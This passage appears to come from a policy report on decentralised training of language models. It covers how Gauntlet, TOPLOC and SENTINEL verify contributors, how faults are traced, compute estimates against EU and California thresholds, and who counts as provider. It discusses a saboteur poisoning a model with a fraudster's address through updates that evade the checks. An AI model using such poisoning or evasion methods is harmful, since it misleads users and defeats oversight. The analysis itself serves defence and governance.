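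The finished model came within half a point of a conventionally trained one on three standard tests. But in each round the validator could score only five miners, while the run merged fifteen updates, so the validator measured the effect of at most a third of the updates.

The test of the rating system was a small simulation with three miners. The rating rose for a miner that trained on twice as much text and fell for one whose model was three rounds out of date. The simulation gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how often Gauntlet would penalise an honest miner. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape detection and a single bad update could do damage before the miner's rating falls. To limit such damage, they scaled every update to the same size. The Covenant-72B team used the median size of the updates as the reference for scaling, so that no miner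 could dominate the average with a very large update.

These checks might not catch the fraudster's address. An update could change the model's answers about one bank without measurably changing its loss on random web text. If the update was otherwise useful, Gauntlet would reward the miner for it.

Gauntlet leaves a useful record, because miners' updates are stored as separate, timestamped files. An investigator could apply the updates one at a time to the right checkpoint and look for the one that introduced the address. This would require somebody to have kept copies, since a guilty miner would have a strong reason to delete the original.

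### Proofs that a machine ran the right model

Prime Intellect's TOPLOC checks machines that run a finished model, including those that generate reasoning traces. The owner of such a machine could save money by secretly running a smaller model and still collect the reward.

As a model generates text, its last layer produces a list of numbers for each token, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. Every 32 tokens, the machine picks the 128 largest, because rounding errors affect large numbers least. It then finds a polynomial that passes through these values at their positions in the list, and stores the polynomial's coefficients as a 258-byte proof.

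The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the largest numbers the model computes with the proof, allowing for small differences. It can process all the tokens at once, whereas the first machine had to write them one by one. This makes checking up to a hundred times faster than writing, according to *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025).

Ong and colleagues had three models answer 400 prompts on different graphics cards and with different software. When the model and prompt were the correct ones, at most 28 of the 128 numbers checked differed in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size. At least 67 differed when the researchers secretly altered the prompt, for example by telling the model always to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used the wrong model. The method rejected any answer with more than 38 differences,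 so it made no mistakes in these tests. The researchers chose that limit after studying how much correct runs differed, which makes the lack of false rejections weaker evidence, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

The proofs are fast enough for everyday use. In the INTELLECT-2 run, producing them slowed the machines by about 1%. Validators checked a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute, and the network penalised and expelled machines that failed. By contrast, an older cryptographic method, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

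TOPLOC can miss small changes to a prompt or slight retraining of the model, and it does not reliably detect some forms of low-precision arithmetic. It also can't show whether a model that needs less compute generated the text before the correct model produced the proof. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added a test of whether the correct model would plausibly have generated that text. They also assigned the problems by formula so that nobody could pick easy ones.

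A machine can fail a check even when its owner has done nothing wrong. Ong and colleagues warn that a customer might search for unusual prompts that trigger false alarms. A damaged download of the weights could also cause a failure, so machines in the INTELLECT-2 run compared a fingerprint of each download with one from Prime Intellect.

These proofs cover only the writing of traces. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect calculated all the gradients on its own trusted machines, so it didn't have to check gradients from strangers.

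### Finding the faulty machine in a pipeline

Checking is harder when each machine holds only some of the model's layers, as in Pluralis-8B. Suppose a machine in the second stage passes on bad numbers. A machine in the third stage that is working correctly uses them and passes on worse ones, and by the fifth stage the results look absurd. A simple check would wrongly flag the machine in the fifth stage.

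SENTINEL, which Pluralis researchers designed for this problem, places a trusted checking program between each pair of stages. The program keeps a running average of the signals that pass through it and flags any machine whose signals stray too far from that average. Checkers further along then attribute deviations in the same batch to the flagged machine. SENTINEL expels a machine after five violations but cancels one violation after 100 clean steps, so a brief glitch doesn't count against the machine permanently. The checkers can run on ordinary processors, which lowers the cost.

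Most tests used a model with 0.6 billion weights, divided among 128 machines. SENTINEL caught many crude attacks perfectly, typically within seven steps. The table shows harder tests, in which malicious machines interfered in several ways.

| Model | Share of flagged machines that were malicious | Share of malicious machines that SENTINEL flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, on three sets of text | 82–92% | 87–92% |
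| 0.4 billion weights, Llama 4 design | 74% | 92% |
| 1 billion weights, DeepSeek-V3 design | 95% | 97% |
| 4 billion weights, Llama 3 design | 95% | 69% |

In the first row, between 8% and 18% of the flagged machines were honest. An operator can tolerate that error rate, since a participant removed by mistake loses little. But a flag would be poor evidence for telling her employer or a court that she had sabotaged a model. In one test on a model with 1.2 billion weights, five of every eight flagged machines were honest.

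Some subtle tampering escaped SENTINEL completely. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that this matters little because interference too small to detect can do only limited damage to training, and their measurements of the model's loss mostly support them. But they tested attempts to disrupt training. Someone who planted a fraudster's address would want training to succeed, so the loss might look normal.

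The system also depends on trusted checkers, honest machines in the first and last stages, and an honest majority in every other stage. A company like Pluralis can supply the checkers and the machines for the first and last stages itself. In a run without an operator, the participants would have to find someone else they all trusted to supply them.

### How much one contributor matters

Avraham and colleagues tested how training is affected when contributors are slow, leave or fail. They used a model with about a billion weights, split into four stages with up to 16 machines in each. Partway through one run, they removed half the machines from each of the two middle stages and then added slower ones. The slowest did about a tenth as much work as the fastest. The loss stayed close to that of a run with equal machines and no departures. When they added 36 machines with very poor connections,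 seven repeatedly failed to complete the averaging and shut down automatically. Learning slowed for a while and then recovered.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the machines' workloads equal but made some machines fail during averaging. Learning slowed badly while fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed each round, and the loss hovered around 3.1. After the last faulty machines were gone, the loss fell from 3.04 to 2.97. The 85% figure is only a rough guide because it comes from one run.

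The 85% counts only machines still expected to take part, so a run can lose more than 15% of its contributors and still reach it. In a stage with 16 machines, two failures leave 87.5% taking part, and three leave 81%. If eight machines leave, they are no longer counted, and the other eight can still reach 100%. A few machines that stay and keep failing therefore harm training more than many that leave. Agora's software now shuts down any machine that fails two out of three consecutive rounds.

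An honest contributor is thus highly replaceable, but a saboteur can't use being replaceable as an excuse. If she had stayed away, someone else would probably have trained honestly in her place, and the model wouldn't have had the defect.

Averaging also makes faults harder to trace. An investigator could test successive checkpoints of Pluralis-8B to find when a defect first appeared, but 25 rounds of averaging fall between one checkpoint and the next. The investigator would still have to search about seven hours of training and some 60 outside machines. Pluralis's membership records could show which machines were present, but not which one caused the defect. The company also collects gradient statistics, but each machine reports its own, so a saboteur could falsify them.

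Even perfect tracing would identify only a machine or an account. If it identified the architecture firm's workstation, the firm would still have to find out who had installed the program and whether a hacker had tampered with it.

### Models that nobody can extract

Investigators can compare checkpoints of Pluralis-8B only if Pluralis gives them access. The company's researchers have also designed a kind of model whose complete weights would never exist in one place. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) aim to prevent a participant from collecting every stage of the model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining.

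The system repeatedly changes the stages in ways that cancel out, so that stages copied at different times don't fit together. For example, if one stage ends by multiplying a number by 6 and the next begins by multiplying it by 5, together they multiply it by 30. The system can double the 6 and halve the 5, and the total is still 12 × 2.5 = 30. But anyone who copied the first stage before the change and the second one afterwards gets 6 × 2.5 = 15. In a real model, the system multiplies the weights on one side of the boundary by a large random matrix and those on the other side by its inverse, then discards both matrices.

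Making 10,000 such changes barely affected perplexity on two models with roughly half a billion and one billion weights, and it added 1.6% to training time. Retraining mismatched stages into a working model took at least 60% of the text needed to train one from scratch. The protection assumes that no person or group controls more than a small share of the machines.

The designers' reasons are economic. Training a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and contributors are unlikely to pay for it if anyone who joins can take the trained model with them. If the model works only inside the network, the network can charge for access and share the revenue among the people who trained it. The code and training data can still be public.

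The same secrecy could make the model difficult to inspect. A safety researcher could read the code and data and query the model through the network. But she would need the full weights to run unlimited private tests, study the model's internal workings, or retrain a copy to see whether dangerous abilities emerged. To find out when a fraudster's address entered the model, she would need complete checkpoints from several points in training, and the design is meant to prevent anyone from obtaining a complete checkpoint.

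It might also interfere with SENTINEL. A checker compares current signals with a running average, and every random change would make that average out of date. The checker could correct the average if it had the matrix, but anyone who collected those matrices could use them to fit old and new stages together.

The network could make an exception and give an inspector copies of every stage, all taken at the same moment. She could then examine the model properly, but contributors would have to trust her not to leak or sell it.

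## How large such runs are, measured against legal thresholds

The best-known compute thresholds in AI law are 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission uses 10²³ as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk, and California uses 10²⁶ to define frontier models. Checking whether a run on other people's computers comes near any of these thresholds mostly takes multiplication.

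### Three runs on one scale

Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens:

- CrowdGPT: 6 × 658 million × 15 billion ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP
- Pluralis-8B: 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP
- Covenant-72B: 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The first figure is a projection that assumes 15 billion tokens of training text, because CrowdGPT's model card gives the number of weights but not the amount of text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, which would give 13 billion. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule in its experiments.

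For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth more than the formula gives. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same passage, which adds about 15% for a model of this shape. Pluralis's nodes also repeated the forward calculation during the backward pass to save memory, and counting the repeats would bring the formula's total to 3.4 × 10²². Pluralis-8B is too small for this to matter, but the choice of which operations to count could put a run just below a threshold over it.

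| Run or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth needed to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdGPT, if trained on 15 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 170,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 390 times |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 170 times |
| Lowest threshold | 10²³ | 100 times |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 21 times |
| Middle threshold | 10²⁵ | – |
| Highest threshold | 10²⁶ | – |

Covenant-72B is the only one of these runs above 10²³ FLOP. Nous Research's Consilience would have come much closer to the 10²⁵ threshold, since its planned training works out at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost half that amount. The early checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested had used only 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

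That checkpoint also shows that compute can be a rough guide to capability, since a rule based on compute alone would have covered the weaker of two models. The checkpoint was well above 10²³ but did no better than guessing on a four-option knowledge test, while INTELLECT-1 was below 10²³ and scored 33%.

### The view from one home

Suppose a gaming card sustains 5 × 10¹³ operations a second, day and night, for 40 days, the length of the Pluralis-8B run:

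5 × 10¹³ × 86,400 seconds × 40 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 58,000 such cards, assuming no losses, and reaching 10²³ would take about 580. If people ran their cards for only eight hours a night, the run would need three times as many.

The assumed speed is realistic. In the five middle stages of Pluralis-8B, where the outside contributors were, roughly 75 machines averaged about 7.5 × 10¹³ useful operations a second each. This was a fifth of their rated speed, so an estimate based on manufacturers' specifications would have been about five times as high. Many of the machines had workstation or data-centre cards, and a gaming card would probably be somewhat slower.

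The employee who leaves her firm's workstation running from Friday evening to Monday morning would contribute about 10¹⁹ FLOP at the same speed. It would take more than 900,000 such weekends to reach 10²⁵. Her computer would do the same work on the day the run crossed the threshold as on the day before. Detecting the crossing requires knowing the model's size and the total number of tokens the devices have processed. The operator normally knows both, but a participant can calculate the run's total compute only if the operator publishes them.

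Legal thresholds apply to a run's total compute, not to any one host's share. A host who lends her computer for a weekend could be contributing to a run far below 10²³ floating-point operations or far above 10²⁵, and she couldn't tell which from the size of her contribution.

The number of participants is also a poor guide to a run's size. In each 20-minute round, a Covenant-72B miner trained on about 11.8 million tokens, which took 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Doing the same work in that time would take 86 of the gaming cards above. The 17 or so miners whose updates counted in an average round therefore did the work of nearly 1,500 home computers. By contrast, a single gaming card could do all of CrowdGPT's projected training in two weeks.

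The model would also be too large for any one of the 58,000 cards to hold. At 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model with about 290 billion weights, which take up about 580 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so holding one copy would take at least 19 cards, and training it would take more. A run of this size on home computers would have to split the model into stages, as Pluralis did, but with roughly a thousand times as many outside machines.

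### What is lost as nodes are added

The 58,000 cards would sit idle some of the time, waiting for data or for each other. Lidin and colleagues calculate that Covenant-72B's miners spent 94.5% of the time training, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1. But these figures don't compare the run with one in a single data centre, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) criticises the lack of such comparisons.

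Pluralis reports that, for each unit of rated computing capacity, its run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a Llama model of similar size. Avraham and colleagues call the gap modest, which seems fair given that contributors used home connections and constantly dropped out. Still, the run needed about 1.6 times as much hardware to process the same amount of text.

The other loss is harder to see, because the machines are busy but the model learns less from their work. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) points out that with DiLoCo, unlike ordinary data parallelism, splitting the same work among more devices changes the result. The copies of the model drift in different directions between exchanges, and some of their progress cancels out when the devices average it.

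Charles and colleagues measured the effect on models of seven sizes. For each size, they used the same amount of text whether they divided every batch among one, two, four or eight copies of the model, which exchanged results every 30 steps. With eight copies, the final loss was 3.9% higher than under ordinary training for the smallest model (35 million weights), but only 1.1% higher for the largest (2.4 billion). With two copies, the largest model did very slightly better than under ordinary training.

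A model's loss falls so slowly as compute grows that closing a gap of even 1% or 2% takes a lot more compute. Epoch AI used these results to estimate that training on eight nodes needs 1.5 times the compute. Going from one node to eight takes three doublings, so each doubling adds about 14.5%. Reaching 10,000 nodes takes a little over 13 doublings, and compounding 14.5% that many times gives about 6 times the compute, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

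This estimate extrapolates far beyond eight nodes and may be too pessimistic. The penalty shrank as the models grew, and newer methods reduce it further. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* compares several of these methods using the same total compute. With eight workers, the newer methods' error was more than 2% below DiLoCo's. The tests went up to 128 workers, so performance with thousands is still a guess.

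Pluralis faced this trade-off during a real run. The last stage of its pipeline, with 16 machines, was holding up all the others. Adding machines would have sped it up, but the company decided against it because the extra copies would have drifted further apart, slowing learning enough to outweigh the added speed.

The two kinds of loss count differently towards a legal threshold. Idle cards perform no operations, so a run needs more cards or more time to reach 10²⁵, but operations whose results partly cancel out still count. If 58,000 cards each trained a separate copy, Epoch AI's method would put the penalty at 8.5. The run would cross 10²⁵ with a model about as good as one a data centre could train with 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A threshold would treat volunteers more strictly than a company with a model of the same quality, unless the law adjusted for how the volunteers had trained theirs.

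### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised training had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The annual figure is approximate, since the same increase over a full five years would be 14-fold a year. The largest runs Epoch counted, including INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest commercial models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Compute for the largest commercial models was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

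Epoch AI doubts that they will continue. It does not expect bandwidth to be the obstacle, because INTELLECT-1 used only two of the known ways to save it. Halving the bits used for each number and sending only a quarter of the numbers would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. A larger model also needs more training text, so the compute would rise about 64-fold. Sending updates while training continues could add another factor of four. Together, these changes would take a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if its organisers could find enough machines.

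Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to judge how many machines such runs might find. One of them, Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Sustaining that rate for 100 days would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold and similar to the training compute of GPT-4.

But Folding@home's protein simulations give each computer a separate piece of work, whereas computers training an AI model must keep combining their results. This is one reason Kryś and colleagues warn against converting Folding@home's raw speed directly into training compute. The peak speed also might not have lasted 100 days. Home computers have since become faster, though. Kryś and colleagues attribute about 94% of the peak to 280,000 graphics cards, which works out at roughly 8 × 10¹² operations a second each. The gaming card in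 the calculation above is six times as fast. Folding@home is better evidence that hundreds of thousands of people will lend a computer to a cause they like than of how large a model they could train.

The other network is Bitcoin. Epoch AI values the network's mining equipment at about $30 billion by multiplying the network's speed by one mining company's costs. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This comparison is weaker still, because the chips that mine bitcoins can't train a language model. It does show how much people have invested in a network without a central owner when the network paid them, though most of that investment was never in people's homes.

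From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that the networks of late 2025 could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute, so rapid growth could last three to six years. At a rate of 20 times a year, however, 50-fold growth would take only 16 months and 5,000-fold growth less than three years, so growth could last longer only if it slowed. Epoch AI's main conclusion, that decentralised runs are unlikely to catch up this decade, doesn't depend on the three-to-six-year estimate.

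### What the runs of 2026 suggest

Epoch AI probably overestimated the speed of Templar, the subnet where Covenant-72B was trained, by a factor of ten. While the model was still in training, Epoch AI put Templar's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the largest AI data centres. The whole run would have taken six days at that speed, but Lidin and colleagues describe 6,190 rounds of just over 21 minutes, which add up to three months. Twenty miners working at the pace of that run would manage about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. If so, Templar was more than 3,000 times slower than the largest data centres.

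Covenant-72B supports Epoch AI's optimism about bandwidth. The model is seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, yet its miners spent only 70 seconds exchanging updates in each round, compared with about eight minutes for INTELLECT-1. But Covenant trained it on only slightly more text, so total compute was eight times as large instead of 64 times.

Growth also seems to have slowed. INTELLECT-1 dates from 2024, and its successor in March 2026 was eight times its size, far smaller than growth of 20 times a year would have produced. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June, used less compute than INTELLECT-1. Pluralis-13B, the company's short test in September, used only about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. These are few runs, and Pluralis was testing its system, not trying to set a record. Still, they provide little evidence that the earlier pace has continued.

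Meanwhile, companies with data centres have kept building. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than six times as many as the largest single site had at the end of 2025.

A run would need only 21 times Covenant-72B's compute to reach the 10²⁵ threshold. If compute growth returned to 20 times a year, a run would get there around spring 2027. At five times a year, it would get there in early 2028. Ignoring efficiency losses, such a run would take about 350 miners like Covenant's three months, using some 2,800 data-centre processors in total. Recruiting 350 well-equipped miners would be expensive, but it is a much more likely way to pass the threshold than recruiting 58,000 homes.

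## Whom AI laws treat as the developer

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to notify the European Commission. California's law on the most powerful models applies to whoever trained a model or started its training. When a company trains a model in its own data centre, both laws clearly apply to the company. When a run is spread across computers with hundreds of owners, the same wording could describe the sponsor, the operator, everyone who joined or possibly nobody.

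### Providers under the AI Act

A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means being the first to supply it there "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. A provider can be based anywhere, but one outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it.

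Someone who only lends a computer does not fit this definition. Each of the 40 sahajBERT volunteers helped to develop a model, but none would be its provider unless they also released it under their own name. The architecture firm whose workstation ran over the weekend fits the definition even less. The Act places its duties for general-purpose models on providers, so hosts and ordinary participants appear to have none.

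The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of who counts as a model's provider. If one company hires another to build a model and the first company then releases it, the first company is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to a website such as Hugging Face, the provider is the developer, not the website. If a collaboration or consortium has various people or organisations develop a model for it and then releases the model, the provider is "usually the coordinator", but it might instead be the collaboration itself, depending on the case.

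The Commission's guidelines do not define "coordinator", and lawyers at Freshfields repeat the guidelines' example without explaining the word. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), who counts as the developer depends partly on contracts, but the example does not mention them. Contracts would often be little help, because networks such as Psyche and CrowdGPT have told contributors so little about the terms of their work.

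"Coordinator" most naturally means whoever organises the training. In most recorded runs that would be the operator, which was usually also the sponsor. But a charity could sponsor a run that a university's engineers managed. If the charity then released the model under its own name, it would probably be the provider, because it would have had the model developed.

The Commission enforces this part of the Act and says it will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines do not cover liability for harm.

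### What follows at each threshold

The amount of training compute largely determines which duties apply.

| Training compute | Who has the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| More than about 10²³ FLOP (EU) | Provider | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | Provider | All of the above, and notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks |
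| More than 10²⁶ operations (California) | Whoever trained the model or started its training | Publish safety information and report serious incidents, with further duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |

The lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP of training compute, is only a guide. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than that and it can produce text, speech, images or video. But the rules don't cover a model above the threshold if it can't do a wide range of tasks well, and they do cover an unusually capable model below it. Nous Research could have argued that its weak early Consilience checkpoint was not a general-purpose model, even though its training took more than 10²³ FLOP.

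The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation. Its earlier reference examples included several models trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. Academic groups and non-profits had trained those models purely for research, and the Commission decided they were not typical of the models it wanted to regulate. The change also leaves out most small volunteer projects.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU, once its training compute crosses 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training begins and to keep checking it. An operator who planned for 200 miners and attracted 400 might have to notify the Commission during training.

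A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The organisers of a decentralised run might have a better argument than most, because they may need far more compute than a data centre to train an equally good model. The Commission says it will consider test results and how far a model exceeds the threshold, so this inefficiency could count in the provider's favour.

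The Act's cybersecurity duty would be awkward for volunteers because it can extend to the physical equipment that holds the model. In a data-parallel run, that equipment would be computers in thousands of homes, each with a full set of weights. The Commission counts a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, as an incident the provider must report. But a participant who keeps the copy she received for training has not broken into anything, and the guidelines do not specify whether keeping it would be a breach. A pipeline run would be easier to protect because most participants hold only one stage of the model.

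### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases its model freely does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, and a provider outside the EU does not need a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights, its design and information about how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. A research-only licence would not be enough, but the provider may forbid particular uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

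The provider also must not make money from access to the model. The European Commission gives the example of a model available only on the provider's own website, where users have to pay or look at paid adverts. The provider may sell optional support if the model works without it.

Covenant-72B probably meets these conditions, because Covenant released the weights under the Apache licence and anyone can use them free. Covenant's miners earned tokens, but paying people to train a model is different from charging people to use it. The model would no longer meet the conditions if users had to buy tokens to run it. A network built on the unextractable models that Pluralis researchers have designed would not meet them either, because it would charge for access and nobody could publish the weights.

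### Whose computing counts

A provider cannot stay below 10²⁵ FLOP by dividing the work among computers with many owners, because the guidelines require it to count all the computing that contributed to the model's abilities. If it creates a model by averaging several sets of weights, it must include the computing that produced each set. DiLoCo and similar methods fit this description quite well. The counting rule would also cover a developer who secretly split a large run among several cloud companies, but the Commission would still have to discover the split.

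An operator can estimate the total by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = machines × seconds of use × rated speed × share of that speed achieved

If machines join and leave, the operator makes a separate estimate for each period and adds up the results. The estimate may be wrong by up to 30%. Every operation counts equally, so using 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones does not reduce the total. The total excludes calculations that a machine repeats only to save memory, as Pluralis-8B's nodes did.

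Reasoning traces seem to count as synthetic training data, though the Commission's guidelines do not mention them by name. For the 10²³ guide, the Commission counts only computing that contributes directly to changes in the weights. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it also counts the computing that produced synthetic training data, including data the developer threw away, unless the data is publicly accessible.

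Suppose a run spent 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on updating a model and, like INTELLECT-2, four times as much on writing traces. The organisers would have to notify the Commission if they kept the traces private, because the total would be 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they published the traces, they could apparently leave out the compute used to write them and report only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's reason for this exclusion is that developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text, but that makes little sense for traces the organisers commissioned themselves.

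The guidelines also leave some doubt about whether to count the compute spent on rejected updates. In an average round of Covenant-72B's training, 17 of about 24 updates went into the model. The rest did not change the weights, which suggests leaving out their compute. But the Commission counts the compute spent on discarded synthetic data because the developer needed that data to select the best, and one could say the same of rejected updates. In a run with a similar share of rejected updates, where the accepted ones took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting the rejected ones would raise the total to about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

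### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of a provider. In the chapter on general-purpose models, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes only how the Commission assesses voluntary codes of practice. Lawyers at Cooley also list the duties for these models among the unchanged rules.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order the provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with no income could in theory still be fined up to €15 million. Withdrawing a model like Covenant-72B would achieve little, because miners and the public already have copies.

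The office sent its first formal requests for information within about a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety and security, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. For now, the organiser of a decentralised run is more likely to receive the second kind of request, because every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary and no known decentralised run has come near 10²⁵ operations.

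Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, also reports that the office has opened a tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. A miner who noticed that an operator was under-reporting the size of a run could submit evidence through one of these tools.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It covers "frontier developers", who have "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The phrase "initiated the training" could cover a sponsor who launched a run without supplying any computers. Unlike the EU's definition, California's does not depend on the sponsor releasing the model under its own name.

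Lawyers and policy analysts have paraphrased the definition differently. The law firm Goodwin (2025) refers to "people" who have trained such a model, Latham & Watkins to "anyone", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* to "entities". The difference matters for volunteers, though not for a developer like Google, because "anyone" includes a single person at home, while "entities" suggests an organisation. It also matters whether a group acting together can count as one developer.

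California's SB 53 is mainly about disclosure. Its duties include adopting written safety frameworks and reporting safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins note that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what other people do with their models, whereas an earlier California bill would have required them to take steps against misuse.

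New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it targets large companies that train the most powerful models. It would be unlikely to apply to a hobbyist or small start-up that organised thousands of volunteers, even if the resulting model was as capable as a large company's.

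US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Fines that large would quickly bankrupt a company like Pluralis, but for a collective run, the board would still need a definition of whom to fine.

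### A volunteer run organised by a company

Pluralis-8B used about a quarter of 10²³ FLOP, so by the Commission's guide it is not a general-purpose model, and nobody had to notify the Commission about it, test it or document it under these rules. The Act's definition also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and Pluralis has not described releasing this one.

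If Pluralis used the same system to train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations and sold access to people in Europe, it would almost certainly be the provider, because it would have designed the model, organised the training and sold the result under its own name. Pluralis would have to notify the Commission, test the model and write the documentation. The outside contributors would have none of these duties.

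The company could do these things fairly easily, since it can calculate a run's compute and assemble the complete model for testing. Its records of who took part would help if the AI Office asked how the company had protected the weights. It could not use the open-source exemption, because the model would pose systemic risk.

It is less clear when a company must notify the Commission. The duty can arise before training ends, but a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. If Pluralis had always planned to sell in Europe, the Commission would expect early notice. If it had not yet decided, or meant to keep the model for its own use, the text of the Act gives no firm answer. Private use can still fall under the Act, since the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company needs it to provide a service to others.

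Under California's law, Pluralis would be a frontier developer once the model passed 10²⁶ operations, because it would have both started and carried out the training. With revenue below $500 million, it would avoid the heaviest duties, however many volunteers it recruited. The revenue test works reasonably well for companies that have to buy their own computers, because training at that scale is so expensive, but it works badly for a company that gets most of its computing free.

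### A token network with a named sponsor

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for it to count as a general-purpose model in the EU but far too little for the rules that start at 10²⁵ FLOP or for California's law. Covenant AI directed the training and released the model, so it fits both the ordinary definition of a provider and the Commission's example of a coordinator. It released the model in March 2026, after the EU's duties began to apply, so it does not get the extra time that the Act gives to older models.

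Nobody had to notify the Commission, and the testing duties for models with systemic risk did not apply. If Covenant qualifies for the open-source exemption, it does not need to prepare the full technical documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training text. Covenant prepared that text itself, so it should be able to write both without the miners' help.

Covenant's dispute with Bittensor probably does not change who counts as the model's provider. Under the Act, that depends on who first placed the model on the market, and a provider remains one after leaving the network that trained the model. Bittensor's keyholders did not choose the model or release it. Their control over payments would matter more if a regulator wanted to stop a run in progress.

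It is less clear who the provider is if other people continue the training. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies another provider's model usually becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Covenant-72B, a third is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A group of former miners could train the model on thousands of scam emails with much less compute than that, so they would usually not become providers. They could still become providers if the training significantly changed the model's abilities or risks, because the one-third figure is only an indication.

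A contest like Teutonic, in which miners took turns improving the best model so far, could repeat this problem many times. Each of its 203 successful submissions could have used less than a third of the compute behind the model it replaced, even if together they did most of the training. The organisers would be the natural coordinator, so there is still someone to hold responsible for the final version. Without organisers, each miner could point out that their change was too small to make them the developer.

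### A run with no operator

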